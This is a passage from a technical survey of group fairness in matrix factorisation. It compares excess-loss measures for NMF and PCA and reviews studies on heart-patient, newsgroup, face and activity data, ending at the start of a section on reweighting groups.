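These errors are not directly comparable because rescaling also changes the records they are measured against. If we convert the new topic back to the original units and refit everyone's weights, the errors are 19% for A and 44% for B. By that measure, rescaling still lowers B's error and raises A's, but B is still reconstructed worse. A report of group errors therefore needs to state which scale it uses.

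Rescaling does not help a small group that has the same features as a large one in different combinations. Suppose the large group has 450 people with features 1 and 2 and 450 with features 3 and 4, while the small group has 50 people with features 1 and 3 and 50 with features 2 and 4. Each feature occurs in 500 people, so all four columns already have the same norm. Rescaling therefore multiplies the whole table by one number, which leaves every relative error and the larger group's advantage unchanged.

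Rescaling also increases the influence of errors in rare features. If a clerk enters a diagnosis code by mistake and it appears in only one record, it gets as much energy as a condition that thousands of patients have. The factorisation may then use a whole topic to reconstruct that record. This is one reason for the filters on rare features described earlier.

### When a simple group does badly

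A simple group can be reconstructed worse than a complex one if it is small enough. We can show this by shrinking the simple group in the two-group test while leaving the features on their original scale. With 500 people in the simple group, each of its three patterns has about 333 units of energy, and each of the six complex patterns has about 83. With 125 people, each simple pattern has the same energy as each complex one. With 100 people, each simple pattern has about 67 units, so the model covers all six complex patterns first.

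| People in the simple group | Topics | Simple group, shared model | Simple group, own model | Complex group, shared model | Complex group, own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 71% |
| 100 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| 100 | 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With three topics, shrinking the simple group raises its error from zero to 100%. The group's own structure does not cause this error, since a separate model with three topics would still reproduce the group exactly. The complex group's error of 71% is entirely due to having more patterns than there are topics. Going from three topics to six removes that error but does not reduce the simple group's error.

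This happens only if the simple group has distinctive features, because otherwise the complex group's six topics could reproduce it too. The group that loses most from sharing a model therefore has few members, features that other groups lack, and a low error when modelled alone. The "Sale" newsgroup in Kassab and colleagues' text data is an example.

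## How much does a group lose by sharing a model?

Some groups are hard to summarise under any model, so a high error alone does not show that a group loses by sharing one. Excess loss is therefore the group's error in the shared model minus its standalone error, which is the error it would have in its own model with the same number of topics.

### Why raw error misleads

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) introduced this comparison for PCA in *The Price of Fair PCA* and argued for it with two pictures. One shows two groups that each lie close to a line, with the lines pointing in different directions. One pattern is enough to summarise either group alone, but a pattern shared by both must favour one group or fit both badly. Example 2 was such a case. Raw error and excess loss are nearly equal in these cases, because each group's error in its own model is close to zero.

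The other picture shows a group B that lies exactly on a horizontal line and a group A that spreads equally in all directions. A model with one pattern reconstructs A equally badly whichever pattern it uses, so choosing the horizontal pattern reproduces B perfectly without increasing A's error. An objective that minimises the worst group's raw error can miss this solution. Suppose each person in A has 2 units of energy on average, 1 horizontal and 1 vertical, while each person in B has 1 unit, all of it horizontal. Whatever the pattern, A loses 1 unit per person on average and B loses at most 1. The worst raw error is therefore 1 for every pattern, including the vertical one, which captures nothing of B and reconstructs A no better than the horizontal one does.

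If A is very slightly stretched, the objective goes from indifferent to harmful. Give A 1.01 vertical units and 0.99 horizontal ones. The best shared patterns under the two objectives are then as follows:

| Objective | Energy lost per person, A | Energy lost per person, B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst raw error | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Smallest worst excess loss | 1.01 | 0.02 |

Minimising the worst raw error reduces A's loss by 2% but leaves almost all of B's data unreconstructed. A's loss would be 0.99 units even in a model of its own, so sharing a model with B causes little of A's high error.

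Kassab and colleagues make the same argument for NMF. If the groups have equal sizes and magnitudes, minimising the largest raw error favours the most complex group. If the groups instead have equal ranks, it favours the group with the most people and the largest records.

### Two formulas for excess loss

Samadi and colleagues subtract squared errors and divide by the number of people in the group, n_g. If X̂_g is the best approximation to the group's own data X_g at the chosen rank, the excess loss is

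(‖X_g − W_g H‖² − ‖X_g − X̂_g‖²) / n_g

Kassab and colleagues leave the errors unsquared and divide by the norm of the group's data:

(‖X_g − W_g H‖ − E_g) / ‖X_g‖

E_g estimates the group's standalone error. This version of the loss is the group's relative error in the pooled model minus its relative error in its own model, so we can state it in percentage points.

**Example 3.** This example has four features, and the model is allowed one topic. Group A has 240 people: 80 have only feature 1, 80 have only feature 2 and 80 have only feature 3. Group B has 30 people, who all have only features 1 and 4. Each feature a person has takes the value 1. The best single topic is (3, 0, 0, 1), which gives feature 1 the most weight because both groups contain people who have it.

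| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 240 | 60 |
| Energy lost in the pooled model | 168 | 12 |
| Energy lost in its own model | 160 | 0 |
| Relative error, pooled model | 84% | 45% |
| Relative error, own model | 82% | 0% |
| Excess loss, Samadi's formula | 0.03 per person | 0.40 per person |
| Excess loss, Kassab's formula | 2 points | 45 points |

A has the larger raw error, but B has the larger excess loss under either formula. One topic can capture at most a third of A's energy, so A's error would be almost as large with a model of its own, while B's would be zero.

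The two formulas can also disagree about which group loses more. Suppose everyone's record has an energy of 1. Group C loses 20% of its energy in the pooled model and nothing in its own. Group D loses 75% in the pooled model and 50% in its own. D has the larger excess loss by Samadi's formula, 0.25 per person against 0.20, but C has the larger one by Kassab's, 45 points against 16. They disagree because Kassab's formula uses a square root, so a given amount of lost energy adds less to the relative error of a group that already loses a lot. Kassab's formula therefore tends to understate the loss to groups that are hard to summarise.

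Noisy records have a similar effect. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) considers PCA on groups whose measurements contain different amounts of random noise. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every feature, any model with r patterns leaves the same amount of it unexplained. The noise therefore adds equally to a group's pooled and standalone squared errors, so it raises the raw error but cancels when we subtract one from the other. The cancellation is exact only when the whole distribution of each group is known, although the paper's simulations with limited data showed the same broad pattern.

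The cancellation fails for unsquared errors. If noise doubled the energy of B's records in Example 3 and neither model captured any of it, B's excess loss would still be 0.40 per person by Samadi's formula. By Kassab's formula, it would fall from 45 percentage points to 7, because B's relative error would be 71% in its own model and 77% in the pooled one.

Samadi's formula, however, depends on the units of the data, so doubling everyone's values in one group would quadruple that group's excess loss. Fries and colleagues also define a version that divides the squared difference by the group's energy, which avoids both this problem and the one with the square root. In Example 3, it gives 3% for A and 20% for B. Noise still lowers this figure, but by less, because it adds to the energy in the denominator. Doubling B's energy would halve its figure to 10%.

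### The total cost of sharing

If we know the best possible standalone error for each group, the squared excess losses add up to the total cost of sharing:

sum over groups of (‖X_g − W_g H‖² − E_g²) = ‖X − WH‖² − sum over groups of E_g²

In Example 3, A loses 8 units more than it would alone and B loses 12 more. The total of 20 is the pooled model's loss of 180 minus the separate models' combined loss of 160. No group can lose less with the pooled model than with its own, because its own model could always use the shared dictionary.

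The standalone errors do not depend on the shared dictionary, so the best standard NMF, which minimises the total error, also minimises the total extra error caused by sharing. However, its objective does not depend on how that extra error is distributed among the groups. In Example 3, group B has 11% of the people but 60% of the extra error.

A group loses nothing by sharing a model once the number of topics reaches the sum of the groups' own ranks, because one dictionary can then hold every group's topics. In Example 3, A needs three topics and B needs one, so four are enough. Groups that share patterns need fewer. In the simulation with three groups of 500, two groups share their three patterns, so without the noise six topics are enough rather than nine. A group can also lose nothing by sharing and still have high errors, as with the horizontal pattern in Samadi's second picture.

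Adding topics does not always reduce the extra error from sharing a model. In Example 1, the extra error is 50 units with one topic, 100 with two or three, 50 with four and zero with five, and all of it is in the reconstruction of group B. It doubles with the second topic because the pooled model uses that topic for A, whereas a separate model for B could use a second topic to remove B's remaining error.

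### Why excess loss can rise while error falls

More topics reduce a group's standalone error as well as its error in the pooled model. If the standalone error falls faster, the excess loss rises. Example 3 shows this for group A:

| Topics | A's error, pooled model | A's error, own model | A's excess loss | B's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 82% | 2 points | 45 points |
| 2 | 61% | 58% | 3 points | 45 points |
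| 3 | 18% | 0% | 18 points | 45 points |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |

A's excess loss rises from 2 points with one topic to 18 with three, although sharing makes A lose exactly 8 more units of energy at each of these ranks. The whole increase comes from the square root, which makes the same 8 units add more to the relative error when A loses little else.

In the ideal fits for the simulation with a simple and a complex group, the complex group loses 1 of its 6 units by sharing a model with one topic and 3 units with three topics, which is a real increase. From three topics to six, the loss from sharing stays at 3 units, but the excess loss in Kassab's formula rises from 29 points to 71, so this increase is only apparent.

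Kassab and colleagues also observed rising excess loss in their newsgroup data. They attribute it to standalone errors falling much faster than errors in the shared model, which makes sense because a group's own model can use every additional topic for that group. Choosing the number of topics that gives the smallest excess loss would therefore be a mistake. With very few topics, excess loss may be small for every group because neither the shared model nor the standalone models reconstruct any group's records well.

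### Estimating the standalone error

Finding the best NMF is NP-hard, so Kassab and colleagues estimate the standalone error, E_g, by fitting standard NMF to the group alone from several random starts and averaging the errors. Their experiments use five runs for each estimate.

They use the average rather than the best run because they want E_g to reflect how hard it is for the algorithm to find a good model of the group, as well as how complex the group is. The average is often higher than the best possible error, so a shared model can do better than the benchmark. Suppose that four of five standalone runs reproduce a group exactly and the fifth stops at a relative error of 40%. The average is 8%, so a shared model that reproduces the group exactly has an excess loss of −8 percentage points.

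When Kassab and colleagues grouped the records of heart patients by sex, at least one group had a negative excess loss at some ranks, whether they used standard NMF or Fairer-NMF, their method for minimising the largest excess loss. With ten topics, the excess losses under Fairer-NMF were consistently below zero. Kassab and colleagues conclude that the groups lost a negligible amount by being represented together in this case.

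That conclusion is reasonable if "cost" means extra error compared with a typical run of standard NMF, but too strong if it means extra error compared with the best model for each group. The best standalone error can't exceed the shared model's error, so a negative excess loss means that the standalone runs were, on average, not the best available. A better search would lower the benchmark error and could reveal a positive excess loss.

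The analyst can rule out a negative excess loss by starting one more standalone run from the shared dictionary and the group's weights, then using the lowest error from all the standalone runs as the benchmark. The multiplicative updates never increase the error, so this run ends with an error no higher than the shared model's. The resulting excess loss may still be too low, because no run is sure to find the best standalone model.

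Conversely, if the pooled run stops at a bad local minimum, the excess loss is partly due to poor optimisation rather than sharing. Giving the pooled model as many starts as the standalone models makes the comparison fairer, though the pooled problem may still be harder to optimise.

### When a small group's own model fits noise

Standalone errors can also exaggerate the loss from sharing a model, because a model with many topics and few people can use its topics to copy individual records. With 20 people and 20 topics, for example, each person's record can be a topic, so the standalone error is zero even if the records have nothing in common. The group's entire error in the pooled model then counts as excess loss.

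A group can show an apparent excess loss even if it does not differ from the rest of the population. Suppose everyone in a large population has exactly one of 100 equally common features, and we pick a group of 20 people at random and allow ten topics. The best dictionary for the population covers ten features, so it captures about a tenth of the group's energy and leaves a relative error of about 95%. The group's own model can use the records of ten members as its topics, which leaves an error of at most 71%. The apparent excess loss is therefore at least 24 points. On new people from the same population, the group's ten topics also capture about a tenth of the energy, so their advantage disappears.

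The concern applies to the "Sale" newsgroup, which had 78 documents in the data that Kassab and colleagues used. They fitted up to 20 topics, and 20 topics is about one for every four "Sale" documents. The largest group, "Computer", had 389 documents, or about 19 per topic. If all documents had equal energy, copying 20 documents from a group and ignoring the rest would give a relative error of 86% for "Sale" and 97% for "Computer".

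"Sale" had the lowest standalone error of the six groups, about 70% with 20 topics. This is well below the error that would result if each topic copied a single document, so some of the topics probably describe words that several documents share. But some of those shared words may be coincidences that would not recur in other sale advertisements. Kassab and colleagues measure the errors on the same documents they used to fit the models, so their results cannot show whether the shared words would recur.

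Theory also suggests that small groups need more caution. *K-Dimensional Coding Schemes in Hilbert Spaces* (2010) proves, for NMF and several related methods, that a dictionary fitted to m records is unlikely to do much worse on new records than the best possible dictionary. The upper bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so it is about 2.2 times as large for 78 documents as for 389. The actual difference could be much smaller.

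### Testing on people the model has not seen

Held-out data would help to separate the loss caused by sharing a model from the effect of fitting noise. The analyst would set aside some members of each group and fit the pooled and standalone dictionaries to everyone else. Keeping both dictionaries fixed, the analyst would then find the best nonnegative weights for the people set aside, once with each dictionary. The difference between the two reconstruction errors is the held-out excess loss.

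*Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) uses the procedure to choose the number of topics in a single NMF model of 92 library events, but does not compare groups. For each year, the researchers fitted the topics to events from the other years, then kept the topics fixed and estimated the weights for that year's events. The held-out error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell by 41.9% when they went from two topics to three, and by a further 13.3% with a fourth. They chose three, partly because those topics changed little when they left out a year.

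Holding out whole people is a limited test because the analyst uses each held-out person's full record to find their weights. More topics can fit that record more closely even if they describe noise. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, avoid this by holding out some people and some features together. They fit a model to the remaining people and features, then use the remaining features to estimate the held-out people's weights and the remaining people to extend the topics to the held-out features. Multiplying those weights by the extended topics predicts the held-out people's values for the held-out features, which were not used in the fit.

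The limitation matters less for excess loss than for choosing the rank, because the pooled and standalone models have the same number of topics and so the same freedom to fit a new record. A more serious problem is that a small group has few people who can be left out of fitting. Owen and Perry found that leaving out half of the rows and half of the columns worked well in simulations. With "Sale", that would leave 39 documents for fitting up to 20 topics. A pattern that occurs in only a few people may also be missing from the data used for fitting, and then no method can predict it.

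Researchers can instead hide individual entries scattered across the table, so that everybody contributes to the fit. *Whole body dynamic PET kernel reconstruction using nonnegative matrix factorization features* (2025), a study of medical scans, hid a random 20% of the entries, fitted NMF to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this ten times for each rank. It did this rather than remove whole rows or columns, which can bias the factorisation. *Co-clustering of Response and Covariate Variables* (2026) recommends a similar scheme for small samples because it needs no held-out individuals.

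These methods do not always produce clear results. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) excludes Owen and Perry's method from its comparisons because earlier researchers had found the method's results unclear or unstable in practice. That criticism concerns choosing a rank, but an unstable error estimate would also make a group's excess loss harder to measure.

Even a reliable held-out test would be biased, in the opposite direction from the in-sample measure. A dictionary fitted to a small sample of a group is worse than the best dictionary for the whole group. Statisticians call this extra error the *excess risk*, and *Geometric Fluctuations of the sinΘ Distance in High-Dimensional Principal Subspace Estimation* (2026) analyses it for PCA. It raises the standalone model's error on new people, so held-out excess loss tends to understate what the group would gain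 from an ideal model of its own. If we use squared errors and the small group has little influence on the shared dictionary, the true excess loss should lie, on average, between the in-sample and held-out figures.

Held-out excess loss can also be negative because sharing a model helps the group. If a small group has the same patterns as a large one, the large group's records help to estimate them, so the shared dictionary may describe new members of the small group better than a dictionary fitted to the small group alone.

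The closest existing test uses PCA. Xu and colleagues analysed activity records from 6,055 people in four age groups, with 288 measurements per person. They fitted shared patterns to 80% of the people and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this over 30 random splits. This checks whether the shared patterns work for new people, but each group's benchmark was a new PCA fitted to that group's test data, so the benchmark could fit noise in the test sample. The effect of this noise may be modest because they used only two patterns, but it could be larger for the oldest group, which had only about 200 people in each test sample.

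Fries and colleagues point out that earlier work on fair PCA gives guarantees only for the data used in fitting. They prove that their own estimates, including those based on excess loss, approach the correct values as the smallest group's sample grows. This supports the estimates for large groups but does not give the size of the error for a group of 78. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues compare pooled and standalone NMF dictionaries on held-out members of a small group, which is the comparison needed to test the "Sale" result.

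A quicker check is to reduce every group to the size of the smallest before fitting the standalone models. For the newsgroups, this would mean drawing 78 documents at random from each of the other five groups, repeating the draw several times, and measuring both errors on the documents drawn. Each standalone model would then be fitted to the same number of documents, so none could copy them more easily because its group was small. If "Sale" still had by far the highest excess loss, its small sample would be a less convincing explanation.

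### Who bears the cost, and whether it is unfair

The groups with the highest excess loss would gain most from a model of their own. Kassab and colleagues describe groups with higher losses as "sacrificing" more by being part of the population. Whether the sacrifice is unjust depends on how people use the model and what they think the groups are owed.

Someone could reasonably object to using a group's standalone error as the baseline. In an example from Fries and colleagues, two groups have the same total variance, but one is harder to summarise. The best single pattern for the easier group captures 90% of its variance, while the best for the harder group captures 60%. Minimising the worst excess loss gives a shared pattern that captures 54% of the easier group's variance and 24% of the harder group's, so each group is 36 percentage points below its own best. A different shared pattern would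 capture 36% of each group's variance.

The equal losses of 36 points are attractive if the goal is to share the burden of using one model. But if people will make decisions from the reconstructed records, the harder group may care more that the model captures less than half as much of its variance as of the other group's. Knowing that they would have been difficult to describe anyway does little to help its members.

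The benchmark is also calculated from the existing data, whatever their quality. Suppose a hospital keeps patchy records for patients who need an interpreter. A separate model might reconstruct those records almost as badly as the pooled one, so the group would have a low excess loss. That low figure would correctly show that sharing a model is not the main problem, but the patients would still be poorly represented, and better record-keeping would help them more than a different factorisation.

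A low excess loss does not guarantee good decisions later on. Xu and colleagues note that their criterion concerns reconstruction, not the broader fairness of decisions based on the results. A model could reproduce most of a group's records but miss the one symptom that matters for a diagnosis. Kassab and colleagues warn that, in medical prediction, reducing the largest excess loss can increase the error for other patients, and that the change may no longer seem fairer if it makes those patients' disease harder to predict.

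## What has been measured on real data?

The most detailed real-data results for standard NMF come from Kassab and colleagues, who used medical records grouped by sex and internet discussion posts grouped by subject. In both datasets, the smallest group had the highest excess loss. But the groups' errors in the shared model were often similar, and the small group had a higher excess loss largely because a model fitted to it alone had a low error. Studies of PCA include more people and show that the smallest group does not always lose the most. There is hardly any evidence on whether poor reconstruction leads to worse decisions about people.

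### Heart patients

The medical data describe 303 patients from Cleveland, and researchers often use them to test programs that predict heart disease. Kassab and colleagues analysed 297 of these patients, in groups of 201 and 96. They removed the diagnosis and the patient's sex, which left twelve features such as age, resting blood pressure and cholesterol. They then fitted standard NMF with one to ten topics.

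With up to five topics, the shared model reconstructed the two groups about equally well. When each group had its own model, the smaller group generally had a slightly lower error than the larger one. The smaller group's excess loss, the increase in error from sharing a model, was therefore higher overall. With more than five topics, the shared model reconstructed the larger group better than the smaller one.

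The slight difference is hard to interpret. Some of it may come from sample size, since topics fit chance patterns more easily in 96 records than in 201. The ten trials don't settle this because they all used the same 297 patients and differed only in their random starts. Their spread therefore measures how much the result depends on the starting point, but not whether it would recur in other patients.

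The features also make the groups look alike, because several of them are well above zero in every patient. If a group's ages average 54 with a standard deviation of 9, a model that gives everybody the average age captures 97% of that column's sum of squares. One topic resembling an average patient can therefore reproduce much of both groups' records, which limits how much the groups can differ.

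Other features are categories recorded as integers, such as chest pain, which is coded from 1 (typical angina) to 4 (no symptoms). NMF treats these codes as amounts, so a patient without chest pain has 16 times as much energy in that column as a patient with typical angina. If men and women differ in the kinds of chest pain they have, this arbitrary numbering affects the reconstruction errors for each group. Giving each category its own yes-or-no column would avoid the problem.

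### Are the women men?

Kassab and colleagues probably have the labels the wrong way round when they call the group of 201 female and the group of 96 male. The documentation at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the dataset, gives the coding of sex as 1 for male and 0 for female. The Cleveland file has 206 ones and 97 zeros, and leaving out the six patients with missing values gives 201 men and 96 women.

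The labels are the same in the 2024 preprint by Kassab and colleagues, so the swap predates the final stages of publication. The code for the experiments is public, and checking how it turns the ones and zeros into labels would show which labelling is correct.

Swapping the labels would leave every error unchanged but reverse the article's conclusion. Kassab and colleagues conclude that standard NMF "inadvertently favored the female group". If the labels are reversed, standard NMF favoured the men, and the women, who were the minority, had the higher excess loss. Anyone citing the study as evidence about one sex should check the labels first.

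### Newsgroups

The second dataset, 20 Newsgroups, is a standard collection of posts from twenty internet discussion groups. Kassab and colleagues sampled 1,500 documents from it, drawing from each of six broad subjects in proportion to its size. They scored the words in each document with TF-IDF, a common method that gives a word a higher score the more often it appears in the document and a lower score the more documents contain it. They fitted up to 20 topics.

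With 20 topics, all six groups had errors of around 90% in the shared model. When each group had its own model, the errors ranged from about 70% to 85%. The shared model captured about a fifth of the energy in each group's data, while the separate models captured between 28% and 51%. "Sale", the smallest group, had the lowest error in its own model and the highest in the shared one, so sharing raised its error by about 20 percentage points.

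This looks like a clear case of a small group losing out, but the subjects also differ in how many newsgroups they combine:

| Subject | Newsgroups | Documents in the sample | Topics per newsgroup when modelled alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 5 | 389 | 4 |
| Recreation | 4 | 316 | 5 |
| Scientific | 4 | 315 | 5 |
| Politics | 3 | 209 | 6.7 |
| Religion | 3 | 193 | 6.7 |
| Sale | 1 | 78 | 20 |

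"Sale" is small because it is a single newsgroup, with as many documents as the average newsgroup in "Computer". The shared model has 20 topics for 20 newsgroups, an average of one each. A separate model for "Sale" has 20 topics for one newsgroup, while a separate model for "Computer" has 20 topics for five. We would therefore expect "Sale" to have a large excess loss even if the shared model reconstructed every newsgroup equally well.

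The published ranges support this reading, because the errors in the shared model were close together while the standalone errors differed by up to 15 points. Most of the variation in excess loss therefore comes from the standalone models. That does not explain why "Sale" also had the highest error in the shared model, although the margin was small. Treating each of the twenty newsgroups as its own group would better test whether "Sale" is unusual, because the groups would be similar in size and each would have 20 topics of its own.

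The low standalone error may partly reflect the small number of documents. In their preprint, Kassab and colleagues described "Sale" as the easiest group to explain with a low-rank approximation, a remark that does not appear in the 2026 article. Advertisements may well be repetitive, but the topics may also be copying individual documents. The earlier figure of 86% for copying 20 of the 78 documents was calculated as if all the documents had equal energy.

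Rescaling the features makes that unlikely, because it magnifies words that occur in only one document. A long post with an unusual vocabulary can then have many times the energy of a short one. If the 20 "Sale" documents with the most energy had half the group's total energy, copying them and ignoring the rest would give an error of 71%, close to the observed figure. An analyst could check the weights for such copying, because a topic that copies one document has almost all its weight in that document.

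Rare words may also explain why the shared model's errors are so high. Twenty topics cannot reproduce thousands of words that each occur in one or two posts, and Kassab and colleagues do not mention removing such words.

### A wider range of groups

Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov tested NMF, PCA and k-means clustering on datasets with much smaller minorities. The largest, *Adult*, contains census records for 48,842 people in the United States, of whom 41,762 are white, 4,685 Black and 470 American Indian or Eskimo. They also used German credit records and data on 30,000 credit-card clients. Across the datasets, they found "sometimes important" differences in average error between groups.

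This supports the general claim that shared models reconstruct some groups worse than others, but it adds little about which groups or why. The NMF results are in an appendix, and the main text gives no NMF error for any particular group. The main-text graphs, which cover k-means and PCA, plot the size of the disparity against the average error, so they do not show which group is worst off. They also compare average errors rather than excess losses.

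The group counts also contain mistakes. For the German data, Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov list 610 men and 310 women, but their breakdown of the same people by marital status gives 690 men and 392 women. For the credit-card data, they list 18,112 men and 11,888 women. The original data use code 2 for women, and 18,112 clients have that code, so the sexes appear to be reversed here too. Mistakes like these do not affect the fitted models, but they can lead readers to attribute a result to the wrong group.

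### Faces and credit records

The measurements that prompted this line of research used PCA. In 2018, Samadi and colleagues applied it to *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a collection of photographs of faces. Each image had 42 × 42 pixels, or 1,764 features. Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov count 10,270 pictures of men and 2,962 of women in the collection, so a higher error for women would not be surprising.

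Samadi and colleagues found a higher average error for women, with a gap of up to 10% of the total reconstruction error when they used 20 patterns. They then drew 20 samples of 1,000 faces, with men and women equally likely to appear, and averaged the results. The women's faces still had the higher error, so the difference in the numbers of men and women cannot fully explain the gap.

Equal sampling leaves two possible explanations. Pictures of women may vary more, perhaps in hairstyle, which would make them harder to summarise with any 20 patterns. Or the shared patterns may fit men's faces better than women's. Excess loss is meant to separate these explanations, and Samadi and colleagues report that it was also much higher for women. Sharing a model was therefore part of the problem. However, their formula does not divide by the group's energy, so greater variation in women's pictures could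 by itself increase women's excess loss.

The second dataset was the credit-card records, this time grouped by education. Samadi and colleagues scaled the 21 features to equal variance because their units differ. They found that PCA reconstructed less educated clients worse than more educated ones. The gap closed only at 21 patterns, where both groups' errors are zero.

These experiments show that PCA can reconstruct a group badly for reasons other than the group's size. They are weaker evidence about NMF, partly because the data are centred, so reproducing the average face does not improve a model's score. A bad random start cannot explain the gap with PCA, though it might with NMF.

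### Activity over a day

The most informative recent study, by Xu and colleagues, used movement data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large US health survey. Participants wore a motion sensor on the wrist for a week in 2011 or 2012. For each of 6,055 people, the researchers averaged activity over the days to get one value for every five minutes of a 24-hour day. They centred each age group's records separately, so only variation within a group counted, and fitted PCA with two patterns.

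They also gave each age group a quarter of the total weight, which removes the effect of headcount. The table gives each group's median excess loss on test data, over 30 random splits:

| Age | People | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6–17 | 1,739 | 291 |
| 18–39 | 1,537 | 151 |
| 40–64 | 1,787 | 85 |
| 65 and over | 992 | 132 |

The youngest group lost the most in 29 of the 30 splits, although it was the second-largest group. The smallest group, people aged 65 and over, lost less than half as much.

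This is probably because children and teenagers were more active in the daytime and their activity varied more from person to person over much of the day. Xu and colleagues do not divide excess loss by each group's energy either, so this variation alone could increase the youngest group's excess loss. The three adult groups may also have similar daily patterns. If so, they would reinforce one another in the shared model and, with 75% of the weight between them, have the same advantage as the two similar groups in Kassab and colleagues' simulation.

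A further comparison is consistent with this explanation. When Xu and colleagues weighted the groups by sample size instead, the 6–17 group's share rose from 25% to about 29%, and the median excess loss of the worst-off group fell from 291 to 266. A group's weight therefore matters in real data much as the theory predicts, even though the smallest group did not have the largest excess loss.

The study also shows excess loss rising as the overall fit improves:

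| Patterns | Variance explained | Excess loss of the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 243 |
| 2 | 45% | 291 |
| 3 | 51% | 415 |
| 5 | 58% | 381 |

These figures are medians over five splits. They use squared errors, so the increase from one pattern to three is not an effect of taking square roots. Some of the increase may occur because the benchmarks can fit more of the noise in the test data as the number of patterns grows.

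Both the sample and the filters limit how far the results apply to the US population. Xu and colleagues did not use the survey's sampling weights, and they kept only people with at least three days of good data, each with at least 16 hours of valid readings. People who often took the sensor off are missing from the analysis, so no measure of reconstruction error can show how well the model would describe them.

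### Is being misdescribed a harm?

It takes a further argument to show that a high reconstruction error leaves anyone worse off. Following the researcher Kate Crawford, Samadi and colleagues distinguish between how people are represented and what goods or opportunities they receive. On this view, a group can have a complaint about a bad description even if nobody uses it to make a decision. Samadi and colleagues argue that if PCA represents men better than women, the result may be "an unacceptable sketch of the world it aims to describe".

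In Example 2, everyone in the small group has the record (0.8, 0.6), and the best shared topic reconstructs it as about (0.83, 0.04). The first feature is nearly right, but the second almost disappears. If the features were breathlessness and low mood, a reader of the model would see people with breathing problems and hardly notice their low mood. A study like the Welsh one, which assigned every patient to a cluster, could then use that description as a label.

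Reconstruction error is fairly direct evidence of this kind of harm, since it measures how much of the records the description leaves out. It is still imperfect. The shared model missed about four fifths of every group's energy in the newsgroup data, but a list of topics can be useful if it contains the main themes and omits only rare words. An analyst would need to read the topics and ask people who know a group whether they recognise the group in them to find out whether it is missing from the description.

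How much this matters also depends on what the description is for. The newsgroup results concern posts about computers and cars, so a high error there harms no social group, though it helps to test the mechanism. But if a published list of the common forms of a disease omits the form some patients have, those patients may find it harder to get doctors to take them seriously, although none of these studies measures that.

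### Does it lead to worse decisions?

Kassab and colleagues warn that if people use NMF to prepare data for a prediction program, small groups could get very inaccurate predictions while the majority benefits. This is plausible, because a program given only the weights cannot use information that the topics do not capture. In Example 2, a person in the small group gets the same weight as somebody who has only the first feature, at a value of 0.83, so no later analysis of the weights could tell them apart.

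But models with the same reconstruction error can lose different amounts of useful information. In Example 1, two four-topic models tie for best, and both give group B a relative error of 71%. Suppose that everyone in B with feature 4 has a certain disease and nobody in B with feature 5 does. In one model, the fourth topic is feature 4 alone, and the weights identify every patient in B with the disease. In the other, the fourth topic is an equal blend of features 4 and 5, so everyone in B has the same weight and a program using the weights can only guess who has the disease.

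A high error can be harmless for other reasons too. The missing part of a record may be noise, in which case leaving it out could even improve predictions. Decision-makers may also use the original records instead of the weights. But Samadi and colleagues point out that many fields run PCA by default before any other analysis. If researchers then discard the original data, the lost information is missing from every later step.

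None of the studies above tests whether a group's excess loss predicts worse decisions about its members. Kassab and colleagues removed the diagnosis from the heart data and, like Xu and colleagues, measured only reconstruction. Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov come closer. In some of their PCA experiments, they compare the average reconstructed value in each group, which they treat as the model's outcome. In a film recommender, this would be the average predicted rating. But two groups can have the same average even if the predictions are accurate for one and useless for the other.

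### Recommenders as a closer test

Error is more directly linked to harm in recommender systems. Many of them factorise a table with a row for each user and a column for each film or product. Most of the ratings are missing, so the program fits the weights and topics to the known ratings, then multiplies the weights by the topics to predict the rest. The system uses this reconstruction to choose recommendations, so a user whose missing ratings it predicts badly is likely to get worse ones.

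A group can also be a minority because its members have given few ratings. In the formula that Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov use for such tables, the total error counts only known entries, so a group's weight is its share of the ratings rather than its share of the users. Suppose 900 users have rated 100 films each and another 100 users have rated 20 each. The second group has 10% of the users but only about 2% of the ratings, and so about 2% of the influence on the topics.

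Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov list poor service to under-represented minorities among the known problems of recommenders. This suggests the concern is realistic, but does not show that minimising total error causes the problem. Users with few ratings would get worse predictions from almost any method, because there is less data about them. To isolate the effect of sharing topics, researchers would have to compare the same users' predictions under shared and separate topics, or give their group more weight and see whether the predictions improved.

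Much of the work on fairness in recommenders also concerns whether items get a fair share of exposure, not whether groups of users get equally good recommendations. Kassab and colleagues discuss two such studies of fair matrix factorisation, both from 2022. A system could do well by that standard and still serve a minority of its users badly.

The heart dataset could already support a simple first test for NMF itself, because it includes a diagnosis for every patient. An analyst could fit a shared dictionary and a separate dictionary for each sex to some of the patients. They could then train one program to predict heart disease from the shared dictionary's weights and another from the separate dictionaries' weights, and compare their accuracy on the remaining patients. A third program trained on the original twelve features would show how much accuracy each group loses when the weights replace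 the features.

The dataset is small for this purpose. If the program were right about 80% of the time for both sexes, and repeated splits let the analyst test it on every patient, chance could still easily produce a difference of several percentage points between the 96 women and 201 men. Only a gap of about ten points or more would be convincing. Comparing the shared and separate dictionaries on the same patients would be more sensitive, because it would not confuse the effect of the dictionary with other differences between women and men.

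## Can a shared model spread the cost more evenly?

A shared model can spread the extra error from sharing more evenly across groups if the analyst changes what the algorithm minimises. The simplest change gives every group the same weight whatever its size, which removes the advantage of large groups but not that of groups with few patterns. Fairer-NMF, the method of Kassab and colleagues, addresses both by minimising the largest excess loss (the error a group has in the shared model beyond what it would have in its own). This usually brings the groups' excess losses close together, but it raises some people's errors, sometimes by more than it lowers anyone else's.

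### Giving every group the same weight

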